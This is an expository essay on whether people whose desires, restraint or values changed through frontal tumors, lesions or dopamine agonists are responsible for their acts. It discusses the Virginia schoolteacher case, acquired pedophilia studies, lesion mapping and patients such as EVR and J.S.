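# Responsibility of agents whose values were changed by lesions, tumors or dopaminergic drugs

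## Three questions about a person whose values have changed

In 2000 a Virginia schoolteacher of about 40, with no record of sexual interest in children, began collecting pornography that included images of children. He later made advances to his young stepdaughter. Doctors found an egg-sized tumor pressing on his right frontal lobe. The behavior faded after surgeons removed the tumor, returned about a year later as the tumor grew back, and faded again after a second operation.

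The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described the man in a case report in 2003, and the Virginia schoolteacher has been a stock example in arguments about responsibility and the brain ever since. He belongs to a wider group. Injuries to the frontal lobes, tumors that press on them and some drugs for Parkinson's disease can all change what a person wants, cares about or manages to hold back. About anyone in this position one can ask:

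- Were they responsible, at the time, for what they did?
- Are they to blame for it after they recover?
- Do commitments they made before the change bind them while it lasts?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if the schoolteacher could have stopped himself and was to blame at the time, he may not deserve the same blame after surgery, now that whatever drove his conduct is gone. (Philosophers call blameworthiness at the time of the act synchronic, and blameworthiness for that act at a later time diachronic.) We can more safely infer that if he was not to blame at the time, recovery cannot make him blameworthy, though he may still owe his stepdaughter an apology or help.

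The question about commitments differs in kind because it concerns what the schoolteacher owed. "Responsibility" is ambiguous here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that people often use the word to mean an obligation, as when they say that one country has a responsibility to assist another, which is separate from whether someone is properly answerable for an act. Suppose the schoolteacher had promised his wife, years earlier, never to keep pornography in the house. If the promise still bound him in 2000, he broke it, and one can ask whether the tumor excuses the breach, but if the change in him had somehow cancelled the promise, there was no breach to excuse.

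### Responsibility, excuse and the law

Being morally responsible for an action means being a fitting target of praise or blame for it. A person can cause harm without being responsible for it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect, and blaming them seems out of place.

An excuse is a fact about the agent or the situation that removes or reduces blame for a wrong act, whereas a justification shows that the act was not wrong. Nobody has offered a justification for what the schoolteacher did, so the argument is entirely about whether there is an excuse.

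Philosophers who follow P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" divide pleas against blame into two groups. Strawson thought that resentment responds to the quality of another person's will, such as the ill will or indifference that an act displays. Some pleas, such as "I didn't see your foot", show that there was no ill will, but others can still demand consideration from the speaker. Other pleas suspend that demand because the person is, for example, a small child or severely ill. Gary Watson gave the two groups their usual names, "excuses" and "exemptions". Strawson allowed that an exemption might be temporary, which matters for a man whose tumor can be removed.

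The schoolteacher fits neither group neatly. His advances were not accidental. Swerdlow said in *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, that "he knew what he was doing was wrong", so the teacher had not lost all moral understanding. He seems to have lacked the ability to act on what he knew, and whether that exempts anybody depends on which theory of control one accepts.

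Moral blame also differs from criminal liability, which is exposure to conviction and punishment by a court. The two overlap because criminal law ordinarily requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a harmful act. In *From Neuroscience to Law*, Pernu and Elzein (2020) give the example of a woman on a subway platform who bumps a man into the path of a train. She is guilty of murder if she meant to kill him, but not if she had a seizure. But the law also makes people pay for damage that no one blames them for, and early Anglo-Saxon law went further, fixing compensation regardless of what the defendant had intended. Plenty of blameworthy conduct, including most broken promises, is also not a crime.

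A court also has to reach a verdict, even though blame comes in degrees. The legal tests may depend on something the moral question does not, since legal insanity often depends on what the person understood. *Mental Insanity Assessment of Pedophilia* argues that two elderly men should count as not guilty by reason of insanity, and stresses that one of them did not understand that his behavior was morally and socially wrong. That argument does not apply to a man who did understand this.

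So the schoolteacher's fate in court is weak evidence about what he deserved. It is also a little hard to establish, because Pernu and Elzein describe him as convicted in one place and acquitted in another. According to the Associated Press, a court convicted him before anyone knew of the tumor, he went to an emergency room the day before his sentencing, and after the operation the judge let him complete a treatment program. If that is right, the tumor affected how the court treated him after the verdict, but not the verdict itself.

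### Expressing a character and answering for an act

Two people can agree that the schoolteacher was "responsible" and mean different things by it, as Watson explained in a 1996 essay, "Two Faces of Responsibility". One may mean that the act expressed who he was, which Watson calls attributability. To call an act cruel or cowardly in this sense is to appraise the person through it, and the fitting response is something like disdain (or, for good acts, admiration). The other may mean that it is right to hold him to account, because he violated a legitimate demand and others may now treat him accordingly. This is accountability, and Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, says that a person is accountable when sanctions are fairly applied to them for what they did. Control matters here because it seems unfair to sanction someone for what they had no way to avoid, whereas merely observing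 that an act was cruel raises no such worry.

Watson was replying to Susan Wolf, who had complained that tracing an act to someone's "real self" is a shallow kind of criticism, like blaming a car's bent axle for the noise. Watson answered that a person's evaluative commitments are about as deep as anything in them, so appraising those commitments can hardly be shallow. That seems right for most people. But Wolf's comparison fits a man with a frontal lobe tumor uncomfortably well, and we cannot assume that what he did in 2000 expressed his commitments at all.

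David Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Attributability concerns the quality of a person's character, meaning their cares and commitments. Answerability concerns their judgment, and depends on whether they could in principle answer "Why did you do that, instead of this?" Accountability concerns their regard for other people, which he ties to the capacity for empathy. Watson holds that people are accountable only for acts attributable to them. Shoemaker treats the three as independent, so someone with a disorder may be an appropriate target of anger but not of disdain, or the reverse.

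When doctors questioned the schoolteacher, he said that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else. This is a strange answer from the standpoint of answerability, because it gives no reason for preferring what he did and reads more like a report that desire had overcome his judgment. Yet he could still show too little regard for a child even as that happened. Shoemaker's division allows both claims to be true, which is a large part of its appeal for cases like this one.

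Not everybody accepts the division. Angela Smith argues that answerability underlies every kind of responsibility. Attributionists, among them T. M. Scanlon, hold that people can be held accountable for any act that reflects their own evaluative judgments, whether or not they had control over it. For an attributionist, the schoolteacher's failure to stop himself would not by itself excuse him, and his accountability would depend on whether his conduct reflected his own judgments. On Watson's view, the schoolteacher might have a bad character for a year and it could still be unfair to sanction him.

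Shoemaker also warns that when leniency excludes people from the community of responsible agents, they tend to lose recognition and respect along with the blame. A recovered patient may not want to hear that his actions were merely effects of a tumor.

### The same man, or a man of the same kind

"Identical" can mean one and the same thing (*numerically* identical) or exactly alike (*qualitatively* identical). Suppose a camera photographs a car running a red light, and over the following year the owner resprays it, dents it and replaces the engine. The car is still numerically identical with the one in the photograph, so the fine still goes to its owner. A showroom car that looks exactly like the one in the photograph is only qualitatively identical with it, so the fine doesn't go to the showroom.

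This distinction matters when people say that brain damage made someone a different person. Phineas Gage was a railroad worker who survived an iron rod passing through his frontal lobe in 1848, and his friends reportedly found him so changed that he was no longer Gage. Later writers embellished the story, but Pernu and Elzein think it still shows a real change. The friends' remark is easy to believe if it is about his qualities, but as a claim about numerical identity it means that Gage had ceased to exist and a new person now had his body and obligations.

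According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, it seems justified to hold someone responsible for a past action only if they are numerically the same person who performed it. John Locke, who based personal identity on consciousness and memory, thought the law already respected this when it declined to punish "the sober man for what the mad man did". A defender of the recovered schoolteacher could therefore argue either that he is literally not the man who made the advances, or that he is the same man but has lost the features that made blame appropriate. The first argument would settle the question if it were true, but it makes a very strong claim, and which changes a person can survive depends on whether identity consists in a continuing psychology or a continuing living body. The second accepts that he is the same man, and assessing it requires an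 account of what blame is for. Old promises raise the same issue, since a promise ordinarily binds only the person who made it.

### Lesions, tumors and dopamine

The orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes, helps a person weigh the value of different options and hold back impulses. It overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. A University of Virginia news item about the schoolteacher links the area to judgment, impulse control and social behavior. Specialists settled the guidelines in *Acquired Pedophilia* by repeated voting. More than 80 percent agreed that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex can potentially cause the condition, because the area matters for impulse control.

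Such damage is puzzling because it can spare so much. *Out-of-Control Sexual Behavior in an Orbitofrontal Cortex-Damaged Elderly Patient* describes a man whose memory, language, attention and abstract reasoning were all intact, and who scored normally on a questionnaire about impulsiveness. He had trouble with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks and must learn to avoid those that pay well at first but lose money over time. He finished slightly ahead but never developed a sound strategy. Someone like this can talk sensibly about right and wrong and then do something ruinous. Frontal damage can also produce apathy as well as disinhibition. *Treatment of Psychiatric Symptoms Associated With a Frontal Lobe Tumor* associates damage on the left more with depression and damage on the right, where the schoolteacher had his tumor, more with impulsivity, though with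 many exceptions.

A tumor can impair this tissue by invading and destroying it, or by pressing on it. Because the skull can't expand, a growing mass pushes the neighboring brain aside, and the pressure can squeeze out enough blood to more or less shut the region down, which the CBS News report likens to having drunk too much. The schoolteacher's tumor displaced his right orbitofrontal cortex and distorted an area next to it. Cells that are displaced or short of blood may work again when the pressure lifts, but dead cells do not recover.

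Doctors sometimes call any damaged patch of brain a lesion, including a tumor, but it is useful to distinguish tumors from tissue that has died or been lost through a stroke, an accident or an operation. Such a loss is usually permanent, although other parts of the brain may partly compensate. It doesn't always change a person for the worse. Pernu and Elzein recount the case of a violent man in his early thirties who shot himself through the jaw with a crossbow, survived with prefrontal damage, and became docile, sociable and "inappropriately cheerful".

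Dopaminergic drugs act on the brain without destroying or displacing tissue. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain's circuits for movement and reward. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce it, which leaves patients slow, stiff and often trembling. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, make up for part of the missing signal by stimulating dopamine receptors directly. Doctors also prescribe them for restless legs syndrome. But the drugs also reach the reward circuits, where the shortage may be much smaller, and some patients develop an impulse control disorder, in which they repeatedly fail to restrain compulsive gambling, sexual behavior, buying or eating. A doctor can lower the dose or stop the drug, which usually weakens the compulsion, though not immediately.

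### Why it matters whether the change can be undone

Reversal matters first as evidence about causes. A man who behaves badly and turns out to have a tumor might have behaved badly anyway. The schoolteacher's conduct stopped when the tumor was removed, returned when it grew back and stopped again after a second operation. Pernu and Elzein treat this as the strongest feature of the case, because it shows that the tumor made the difference. They are probably right about the cause. The first recovery alone would be weaker evidence, since he had also just faced prison and went on to complete the treatment program, but the relapse and the second recovery make coincidence hard to believe. This test isn't possible with a permanent lesion. We can only compare the person before and after it, and other events in between could also explain the change.

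A reversible cause does not necessarily excuse what someone does. Drunkenness wears off, but most people still blame a drunk driver because he chose to drink. They would not blame him if someone had spiked his drink. In both cases the alcohol made the difference and then wore off, so the excuse must come from something else. The argument that the man is innocent because of his tumor has another gap. The tumor presumably acted through what he wanted and decided, so his wants and decisions made a difference too. Pernu and Elzein see this difficulty and grant that one could regard the tumor as having been part of him. They reply that in practice people regard it as alien to him, which accurately describes the common reaction but does not show that it is correct.

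Reversibility also affects which questions arise. When surgery works, the recovered person can look back on the conduct, and others have to decide how to treat him. After a permanent lesion, the person doesn't recover. He may have the new dispositions for forty years, and at some point it becomes odd to keep calling them an intrusion. Reversibility matters for promises too, because a wife whose husband is likely to be himself again after an operation can wait, and a promise might survive that interval when it would not survive a permanent change. With a drug, somebody also chooses the dose. A patient who notices his gambling and doesn't tell his doctor has made a decision that someone with an undiscovered tumor can't make.

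Removing the tumor cannot by itself show what the tumor had changed. Burns thought it might have released urges the schoolteacher already had, but said he did not know. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases of sexual offending against children that began with a neurological disorder, and concluded that they look more like general impulsivity or hypersexuality than a true change of sexual interest. If so, "changed values" may be the wrong description of many of these people, including the schoolteacher, whose case is the most famous.

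## What tumors change: desire, restraint or values

If "changed values" is the wrong description of the Virginia schoolteacher, the tumor must have changed something else. The obvious candidates are his desires and his ability to restrain them. A desire here is an attraction to something, whether or not the person approves of it. Restraint is the ability not to act on a desire when the person judges that they shouldn't. A person's values are the standards by which they judge their desires and conduct. Having a value involves caring about the standard as well as being able to state it.

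Suppose a man who has kept to a strict diet for ten years begins eating cake every night. He may have started to crave cake, which never used to tempt him. He may always have craved it but have now lost the ability to stop himself. Or he may no longer care about his health and so see no reason to stop. His wife could not tell from the empty plates which of these had happened.

### How to tell them apart

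A new desire should show up in what arouses the person. If a man has become attracted to children, we would expect him to fantasize about them and to prefer them even when adults are available, while his temper and spending stay the same. If he has lost restraint instead, he should also lose control in other ways, such as by overeating, shouting or propositioning strangers. He should act impulsively in places where he is likely to be caught, and do badly on tests that require him to suppress a habitual response. He may also dread his own behavior and ask for help with it. If his values have changed, he will have no reason to dread his behavior and will probably not understand why others object to it. He may also give odd answers about right and wrong, even on topics unrelated to sex.

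In practice, weakened restraint and changed values can produce the same behavior. A man who commits an offense with the door open may be too impulsive to close it, or he may not think he is doing anything he needs to hide.

Desire and restraint are also hard to separate in principle, because some restraint operates before a person feels any desire. Joyal describes a model of sexual arousal in which inhibition works at three points: it keeps arousal from emerging, makes an unsuitable person seem sexually irrelevant, and stops someone who is already aroused from acting. Damage to the mechanism that rules out unsuitable people could leave a man feeling an attraction he has never felt before. He would experience the loss of inhibition as a new desire.

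### The schoolteacher's case in order

Before 2000 the schoolteacher had no known sexual interest in children, and Joyal counts him among the patients with no prior interest. Accounts of the case usually add that he had liked adult pornography since his teens. After the change, he collected child pornography and made advances to his stepdaughter, but he also solicited prostitutes. He reportedly hid this behavior, which suggests that he knew how other people would see it and could still plan to keep it from them.

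After a court convicted him, he could enter a treatment program instead of going to prison. In the usual account, the program expelled him because he kept asking staff and other participants for sex. This is some of the best evidence about his restraint, because he wanted to stay out of prison, knew what would send him there, and only had to refrain from asking people for sex while the program lasted.

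He then went to the University of Virginia hospital with a headache. The Hook's *Pedophile fix*, a local newspaper story, describes him as charming and intelligent but unable to stop leering at the nurses, and says he talked about raping his landlady. In LEAD Action News, Burns reports instead that the man said he was afraid he would rape her. Someone who goes to a hospital because he fears he will commit rape still objects to it and doubts that he can restrain himself, whereas someone who announces a plan to do it may have lost that objection.

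Burns also recalled that the man would break off a conversation with his doctor to ask women into bed, and didn't care that he had urinated on himself or what anyone thought of him. He could not write or copy drawings normally. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) lists poor balance and incontinence among his other symptoms. These findings led the doctors to order the scan that revealed the tumor.

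After surgeons removed the tumor, the behavior faded, and the man completed a treatment program like the one that had expelled him. About a year later, by the usual account, he had headaches again and had secretly gone back to collecting pornography. A scan showed that the tumor had regrown. Surgeons operated again, and the behavior faded again. Swerdlow said the man was relieved to have an explanation for what he had done.

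There is a strong case that the tumor weakened his restraint, since he acted against his own obvious interests, with many kinds of people, and in front of doctors who were diagnosing him. It is much less clear whether he also had a new desire. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia*, a research review, treats his conduct as a possible expression of an underlying pedophilic orientation that he could no longer control. He had denied any such interest before, but this is weak evidence against that view because few men would admit to it.

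Swerdlow reports that the schoolteacher knew his acts were wrong, and Scarpazza and colleagues also record his moral reasoning as spared. But a person can know that something is wrong without caring very much. Mendez described four patients who had committed crimes and had frontotemporal dementia, a disease that wastes the frontal and temporal lobes. They understood what they were doing and what might follow, but were not concerned enough to be deterred. The schoolteacher's indifference to wetting himself looks a little like this, but his fear about the landlady suggests that he kept at least some of the concern that Mendez's patients had lost.

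### A pediatrician who did not see the gravity

Sartori, Scarpazza and Codognotto (2016), in *An unusual case of acquired pedophilic behavior*, reported on a man whose tumor compressed both his orbitofrontal cortex and his hypothalamus, which helps regulate hormones and basic drives. The tumor was a clivus chordoma, which grows from the bone at the base of the skull. The same researchers give more detail about the case in *Pedophilia emerging in a 64 years old pediatrician*, an account for general readers in Atlas of Science.

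A respected 64-year-old pediatrician, married for over 40 years, was caught behaving sexually toward a girl in a kindergarten doctor's office. He had left the door wide open. His wife said that he had become irritable about two years earlier. Later he stole postcards from museum shops while they were traveling, and one night he looked at adult pornography without worrying that she might walk in. He cried or laughed for no reason, had trouble reading other people's emotions, and took thousands of photographs a day. When he was arrested, he seemed not to realize how serious his behavior was, either morally or legally. After surgeons removed his tumor, all of this receded, along with his tunnel vision and double vision.

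The schoolteacher hid his conduct, feared what he might do next and gave a reason for failing to stop, whereas the pediatrician, as far as we can tell, saw little to hide or fear. The stolen postcards suggest that the pediatrician had lost restraint too, but his reaction to his arrest is hard to explain by weak restraint alone, because a man who has only lost control should still be appalled when he is caught.

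The researchers think the tumor's pressure on his hypothalamus altered his sexual drive, so that children came to arouse him, and its pressure on his orbitofrontal cortex impaired his inhibition, his moral reasoning and his grasp of emotion. If they are right, one tumor changed his desires, his restraint and his values. The claim about the orbitofrontal cortex has independent support, because tests showed frontal lobe problems before his brain scan. The claim about the hypothalamus is more speculative. The researchers needed to explain the attraction to children, and the scan showed a displaced hypothalamus that might do so, but the schoolteacher's tumor was in the orbitofrontal cortex and he also made advances to a child.

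Sometimes the evidence about an offender's values comes only after the tumor has been removed. One of the two men in *Mental Insanity Assessment of Pedophilia*, in his sixties, had a large meningioma (a usually benign tumor of the brain's lining) over the right frontal and parietal lobes. Psychiatrists examined him nine months after surgeons removed it, and by then he understood that he had done wrong. Nobody knows whether he understood this when he offended. He still had great difficulty suppressing automatic responses, and the researchers infer that he had the same difficulty when he offended. That is plausible, but removing a tumor that large can itself damage the brain.

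### A new attraction or a general loss of inhibition

Individual histories leave a lot of room for interpretation, so researchers have also pooled them, though their counts differ. Scarpazza and colleagues found 19 cases in 17 papers, the expert consensus paper *Acquired Pedophilia* reports 25 offenders in 21 papers, and Joyal found 64 cases in 29 publications. Different inclusion rules explain much of the gap. Scarpazza and colleagues required a clearly identifiable neural basis for the behavior, whereas 24 of Joyal's cases come from a single 1947 report on the after-effects of encephalitis, and he could not record those men's ages or earlier sexual interests.

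Joyal searched five databases for reports in English, French and German up to June 2021 and excluded those without evidence of brain damage. The behavior began at an average age of about 53, whereas pedophilia that is not caused by brain damage usually appears in adolescence or early adulthood. Most patients had also committed other impulsive acts, both sexual and nonsexual. Some shoplifted, gorged on food or went bankrupt, and some exposed themselves or propositioned adults. This pattern fits a general failure of inhibition better than a mere change in the object of their sexual interest.

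Mohnke and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in a 2014 review, which Joyal quotes. Brain pathology had not led specifically to pedophilia in any of the cases they examined. Most of the abuse occurred alongside hypersexuality, poor impulse control, cognitive deficits or a wider change of personality.

This objection has two versions, which differ in what they imply about the kind of person the patient was before. On the first, the damage released an attraction he already had. *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* suggests that hypersexuality may have unmasked a predisposition in two professional men who became more sexually active late in life, one with frontotemporal dementia and the other with scarring in both hippocampi. On the second, the patient had no special interest in children but became less selective, so he approached children along with everyone else.

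Joyal's data support the less selective version. Only 26 of the 64 case reports gave enough information about the patient's earlier sexual interests, and in 5 of those 26 (19 percent) the man had been interested in children before the damage. That percentage is probably too low, because an interest that a man never acted on leaves no record, and someone facing trial has a strong reason to deny it. If we treat the other 38 cases as unknown, between 5 and 43 of the 64 had an earlier interest.

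Joyal also found that all but one of the 64 patients were men, which fits better with the release of an existing attraction. If frontal damage simply removed a filter, women with similar damage should offend too, and they hardly ever seem to. Joyal says he cannot explain this but suggests that hormones or genes linked to sex drive may play a part. An obvious alternative is that the damage releases an attraction that was already much more common in men.

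Joyal does not think these patients acquired a real attraction to children, though he notes that earlier researchers had attributed a true change of sexual interest to damage around the amygdala, in the temporal lobe. Patients' sexual fantasies could settle the question, but most published cases don't describe them. Psychiatric manuals allow a diagnosis of pedophilic disorder based on behavior alone, so doctors who reported these cases had little need to ask about fantasies. Joyal suggests that future studies do so.

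Scarpazza and colleagues defend the view that brain damage can produce pedophilic behavior in someone without latent urges. All 19 patients they studied had general problems with impulse control and seven were hypersexual, which agrees with Joyal. Nine also had impaired moral judgment or social understanding, such as difficulty telling right from wrong or working out what someone else was thinking. Four did not, and the reports on the other six didn't say. So among the 13 patients for whom there is information, impairment like the pediatrician's was more common than intact understanding like the schoolteacher's.

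The researchers argue that a man who can't control his impulses and also can't understand what his conduct means to a child may offend even if he had no hidden attraction to children before. Neither failure would be enough by itself. The researchers admit that this explanation needs more work. It doesn't easily fit four of their own patients, including the schoolteacher, who had kept their moral judgment. To keep the explanation, they would have to say that those four had lost some other part of social understanding, such as empathy.

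The same study compared these patients with people whose pedophilia is idiopathic, meaning it has no known cause. The researchers combined 19 brain imaging studies covering 436 people with pedophilia and 449 controls, and found no brain region where the results significantly converged. But lesions in the acquired cases mapped onto a shared network. The researchers take this as evidence that the two are distinct disorders. They may well be, given how differently they begin, but the imaging comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers used completely different statistical methods for the idiopathic and acquired cases.

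### What the experts agreed on

The guidelines in *Acquired Pedophilia* come from a Delphi process, in which experts rate statements, see the group's ratings and rate the unresolved statements again. Thirteen researchers who had published cases rated 72 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A group of journal editors then rated the results. A statement became a recommendation only if at least 75 percent of each group rated it 4 or 5, and the final list contains 63 recommendations.

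One recommendation is that impulse control and moral judgment can fail separately. A patient may be driven by an impulse to do something he knows is wrong, or he may be able to control himself but not see that the act is wrong. Of the experts, 92.3 percent agreed, as did 82.7 percent of the editors. The same share of experts agreed that the condition appears in people who had never shown pedophilic interests or urges, and that it cannot be the only symptom of a brain injury.

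The organizers first proposed that these patients in most cases have too little moral judgment to understand that their actions are wrong. That statement failed, with only 53.9 percent of the experts agreeing. Agreement rose to 84.6 percent when the statement said only that patients *might* have impaired moral judgment. Barely half of the experts agreed that any lesion affecting the hypothalamus can potentially cause acquired pedophilia, but 92.3 percent accepted that such lesions can potentially contribute to it. So the experts do not endorse a general claim that these patients do not understand that their actions are wrong, and they are cautious about the anatomical explanation for the pediatrician's supposed change of desire.

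These percentages seem more precise than they are, since with 13 experts, 92.3 percent means that one person did not agree. The experts, including Swerdlow, had also published cases of acquired pedophilia, so they were unlikely to doubt that it exists. The organizers invited 560 editors and 40 took part, of whom 90 percent already believed that pedophilia can be a symptom of a medical condition. The votes reflect the opinions of specialists in a small field and rest on the same few dozen case reports as the reviews.

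### What removing the tumor can show

The schoolteacher's first recovery proves little by itself, since it came just after he had faced prison, and he may have expected the surgery to cure him. Scarpazza and colleagues' paper also lists medroxyprogesterone acetate among his medications. Doctors sometimes prescribe this hormone to reduce men's sexual drive, so the strength of his recovery as evidence depends partly on when he was taking it.

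The relapse counts against fear of prison and faith in the surgeons as explanations for his recovery, since either should have kept him well. His behavior had also changed again before the scan showed any regrowth. Had the scan come first, he or his doctors might have been looking for trouble. Experimenters often test a treatment on a single person by giving it, withdrawing it and giving it again, and the schoolteacher's illness happened to follow that pattern.

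The sequence shows that the conduct would not have occurred without the tumor, which is how Pernu and Elzein define making a difference. Many other things may have been necessary too, just as a fire needs more than oxygen to start. The same tumor in a man with different habits, or one who did not live with a child, might have led to gambling or nothing worse than rude remarks.

We also cannot tell from the sequence which of the three changes took place. Removing the tumor would have ended the schoolteacher's conduct whether it had given him a new desire, weakened his restraint over an old one or suppressed some of his values. To distinguish these possibilities, someone would have had to question him carefully about his fantasies and attitudes before the first operation, between the two operations and afterwards.

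The pediatrician's recovery is weaker evidence that the tumor caused his behavior, because the behavior disappeared only once and he had just been arrested, which could easily have stopped him from offending. But an arrest would not have cured his double vision or restored his ability to recognize emotions, so it is reasonable to think the tumor explains most of what happened to him.

When nothing can be removed, researchers have to rely on timing. In the meningioma case, children and parents said they had seen the man masturbating near the school fence over the previous year and a half, but never before that. This fits a slowly growing tumor. But he had made sexual comments to women during his military service decades earlier, so he had some history of sexual misconduct. Retirement, bereavement and depression are also common enough that one of them will often coincide with a change in behavior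 late in life.

### Mapping where the damage leads

The lesions in these cases are in different parts of the brain, including the right frontal lobe, the hippocampus and the brainstem. Researchers use lesion network mapping to look for what they share. The method is based on the idea that damage in one place disturbs other places connected to it. Researchers first trace each patient's lesion onto a standard brain. They then use scans of healthy people at rest to find every region whose activity rises and falls together with activity at the site of the lesion. Finally, they overlay the resulting maps to see which regions are connected to most or all of the lesions.

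Darby and colleagues applied this method to crime in a 2018 study, *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*. They studied 17 patients whose criminal behavior had a documented connection in time with a brain lesion. No single region was damaged in all of them, but every lesion was connected to the same network, and the researchers found the same pattern in another 23 cases where the timing was less certain. The network included regions associated with moral judgment, value-based decisions and understanding other minds, but not those associated with cognitive control. This seems to favor changed values over lost restraint, which is surprising given how impulsive many of these patients are.

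Scarpazza and colleagues used the same method on their 19 cases, with scans from 100 healthy people, and got a more mixed answer. They found that 95 percent of the lesions belonged to one network. It included regions associated with understanding what other people think, such as the posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus near the back of the brain. It also included the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides, and the researchers linked the right side with inhibiting actions.

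Inferring a psychological change from a map like this is risky, because one brain region can take part in many activities, and knowing that the region is affected is little evidence of which activity has gone wrong. The database that Scarpazza and colleagues used to interpret their results associates the right orbitofrontal region with tasting food as well as with emotion and inhibition, and no one proposes that a change in taste led these men to offend.

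The maps have other weaknesses. Scarpazza and colleagues had the original scans for only two patients. They worked from published pictures for six, used an average pattern of damage for four with dementia, and traced the rest from written descriptions. Their connectivity data came from healthy volunteers rather than the patients. They also did not compare the patients with people who had similar lesions but had never offended. Some parts of the brain are connected to almost all the others, so lesions can share a network even if that network does not explain what the patients did.

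In *White matter disconnection in acquired criminality* (2025), Kletenik and colleagues compared 17 patients whose criminal behavior began after a brain injury with 706 people whose lesions had caused other symptoms. The damage most associated with crime was to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibers connecting the orbitofrontal cortex with the front of the temporal lobe. This suggests that this connection in particular matters, although the study included only 17 patients with acquired criminal behavior. Losing a link between areas involved in emotion and areas involved in decisions could affect restraint or values.

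### Most people with frontal damage commit no crimes

All the studies of this kind start with offenders and look back at their brains. This is a good way to find out what offenders with lesions have in common. But because it leaves out people with similar lesions who never offended, it provides very little evidence about what a lesion will do, including how likely it is to lead to an offense.

Joyal notes that the vast majority of patients with neurological disorders do not abuse children, and most people with frontal damage never commit any crime.

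The fact that other people with frontal tumors manage to behave doesn't show that the schoolteacher was responsible. Most people who smoke never get lung cancer, but smoking still causes the cancer of many who do. Similarly, the tumor could have made all the difference to him despite the low odds, and his relapse and second recovery suggest that it did. But because the odds are low, we can't argue from a scan alone. Pernu and Elzein likewise say that we need independent evidence that a person lacked control before a neural abnormality can help to explain the lack. In the Delphi panel, 84.6 percent of the experts and all of the editors said that a neurological condition is not enough by itself for a finding of insanity, and that someone has to assess its effect on moral reasoning and impulse control.

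Charles Whitman is the best-known example of someone found to have a brain tumor without other evidence that it caused his behavior. In August 1966 he killed his mother and his wife, then shot people from a tower at the University of Texas until police killed him. He had left a note asking for an autopsy, which found a small brain tumor. An expert commission thought the tumor could conceivably have contributed to his actions but could not establish that it had. Whitman had prepared his attack with some care, which does not look like a sudden failure of restraint. It might fit a change in what he wanted or cared about, but his other troubles could also explain such a change. Because the tumor was found after his death, no one could remove it and see whether he behaved differently.

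## Knowing what is wrong and being able to act on it

Most people who think an act is wrong feel some reluctance to do it. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man, EVR, who could still say how people ought to behave but could no longer manage to behave that way himself. His case gave rise to the term *acquired sociopathy*, which means antisocial or irresponsible conduct that begins after frontal damage in someone who previously behaved normally. Swerdlow said that the Virginia schoolteacher knew he was doing wrong, but perhaps he knew it only in the way that EVR did.

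### EVR

According to *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, EVR was the comptroller of a home-building firm. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* adds that he was happily married, had two children and was a leader in his community. Surgeons then removed a large meningioma from under his frontal lobes, and the operation left both lobes damaged. Afterwards he could not hold a job, lost his money in business ventures that were bound to fail, and went through two divorces. He needed two hours to get ready for work and sometimes spent the whole day shaving and washing his hair, according to the 1985 report quoted in Jasser's *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (2017).

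EVR was still intelligent and still knew how people are supposed to treat each other. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested his social knowledge. In one test he predicted what would happen next in a cartoon. In another, the moral judgment interview, he discussed dilemmas such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, report that his social knowledge was intact on both tests. Damasio later recalled that EVR listed several sensible ways to handle an imaginary problem, then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

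Damasio thinks people normally have a slight bodily reaction when they consider an option that has turned out badly before. He calls these reactions somatic markers and thinks they steer people away from bad options before they have finished reasoning. His group found that patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat when they looked at pictures of disasters and mutilation unless researchers asked them to describe the pictures. In the Iowa Gambling Task, these patients kept choosing from the losing decks and, unlike healthy players, did not sweat before a risky choice.

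"Sociopathy" is a slightly unfair word for EVR's condition, since he mainly harmed himself. Most of the patients Damasio's group has studied whose brains were damaged in adulthood do not steal or attack people either. Jasser argues that such patients have trouble acting on norms in general, including ordinary prudence, and that their moral failures are one part of this. If she is right, that is some evidence that they are unable to act on norms rather than selfish, because selfish people would still look after their own interests.

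### J.S.

J.S. was much more dangerous. In November 1996, J.S., a 56-year-old electrical engineer, arrived unconscious at an emergency department with an injury to the front of his head. A scan showed damage to the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and probably to the left amygdala. A relative said he had been quiet, rather withdrawn and never aggressive. In the hospital he hit nurses, threw furniture and once kept pushing a woman around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. He expressed no regret and blamed other people, saying, for example, that they had been too slow.

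Blair and Cipolotti compared him with healthy men, ten prisoners (five of them psychopaths), and C.L.A., a patient who had severe problems with planning and self-monitoring but behaved normally.

| Test | J.S. | C.L.A. | Psychopathic prisoners (average) | Other prisoners (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusted faces recognized (of 20) | 4 | 20 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| Anger correctly attributed to characters in stories (of 10) | 0 | 10 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
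| Embarrassment correctly attributed (of 20) | 0 | 9 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Stories understood that depend on what characters think (of 24) | 24 | 24 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Breaches of social norms noticed (of 11) | 1 | 11 | 9.75 | 8.5 |
| Seriousness assigned to breaches of convention (of 90) | 84 | 26 | 79.6 | 29.8 |

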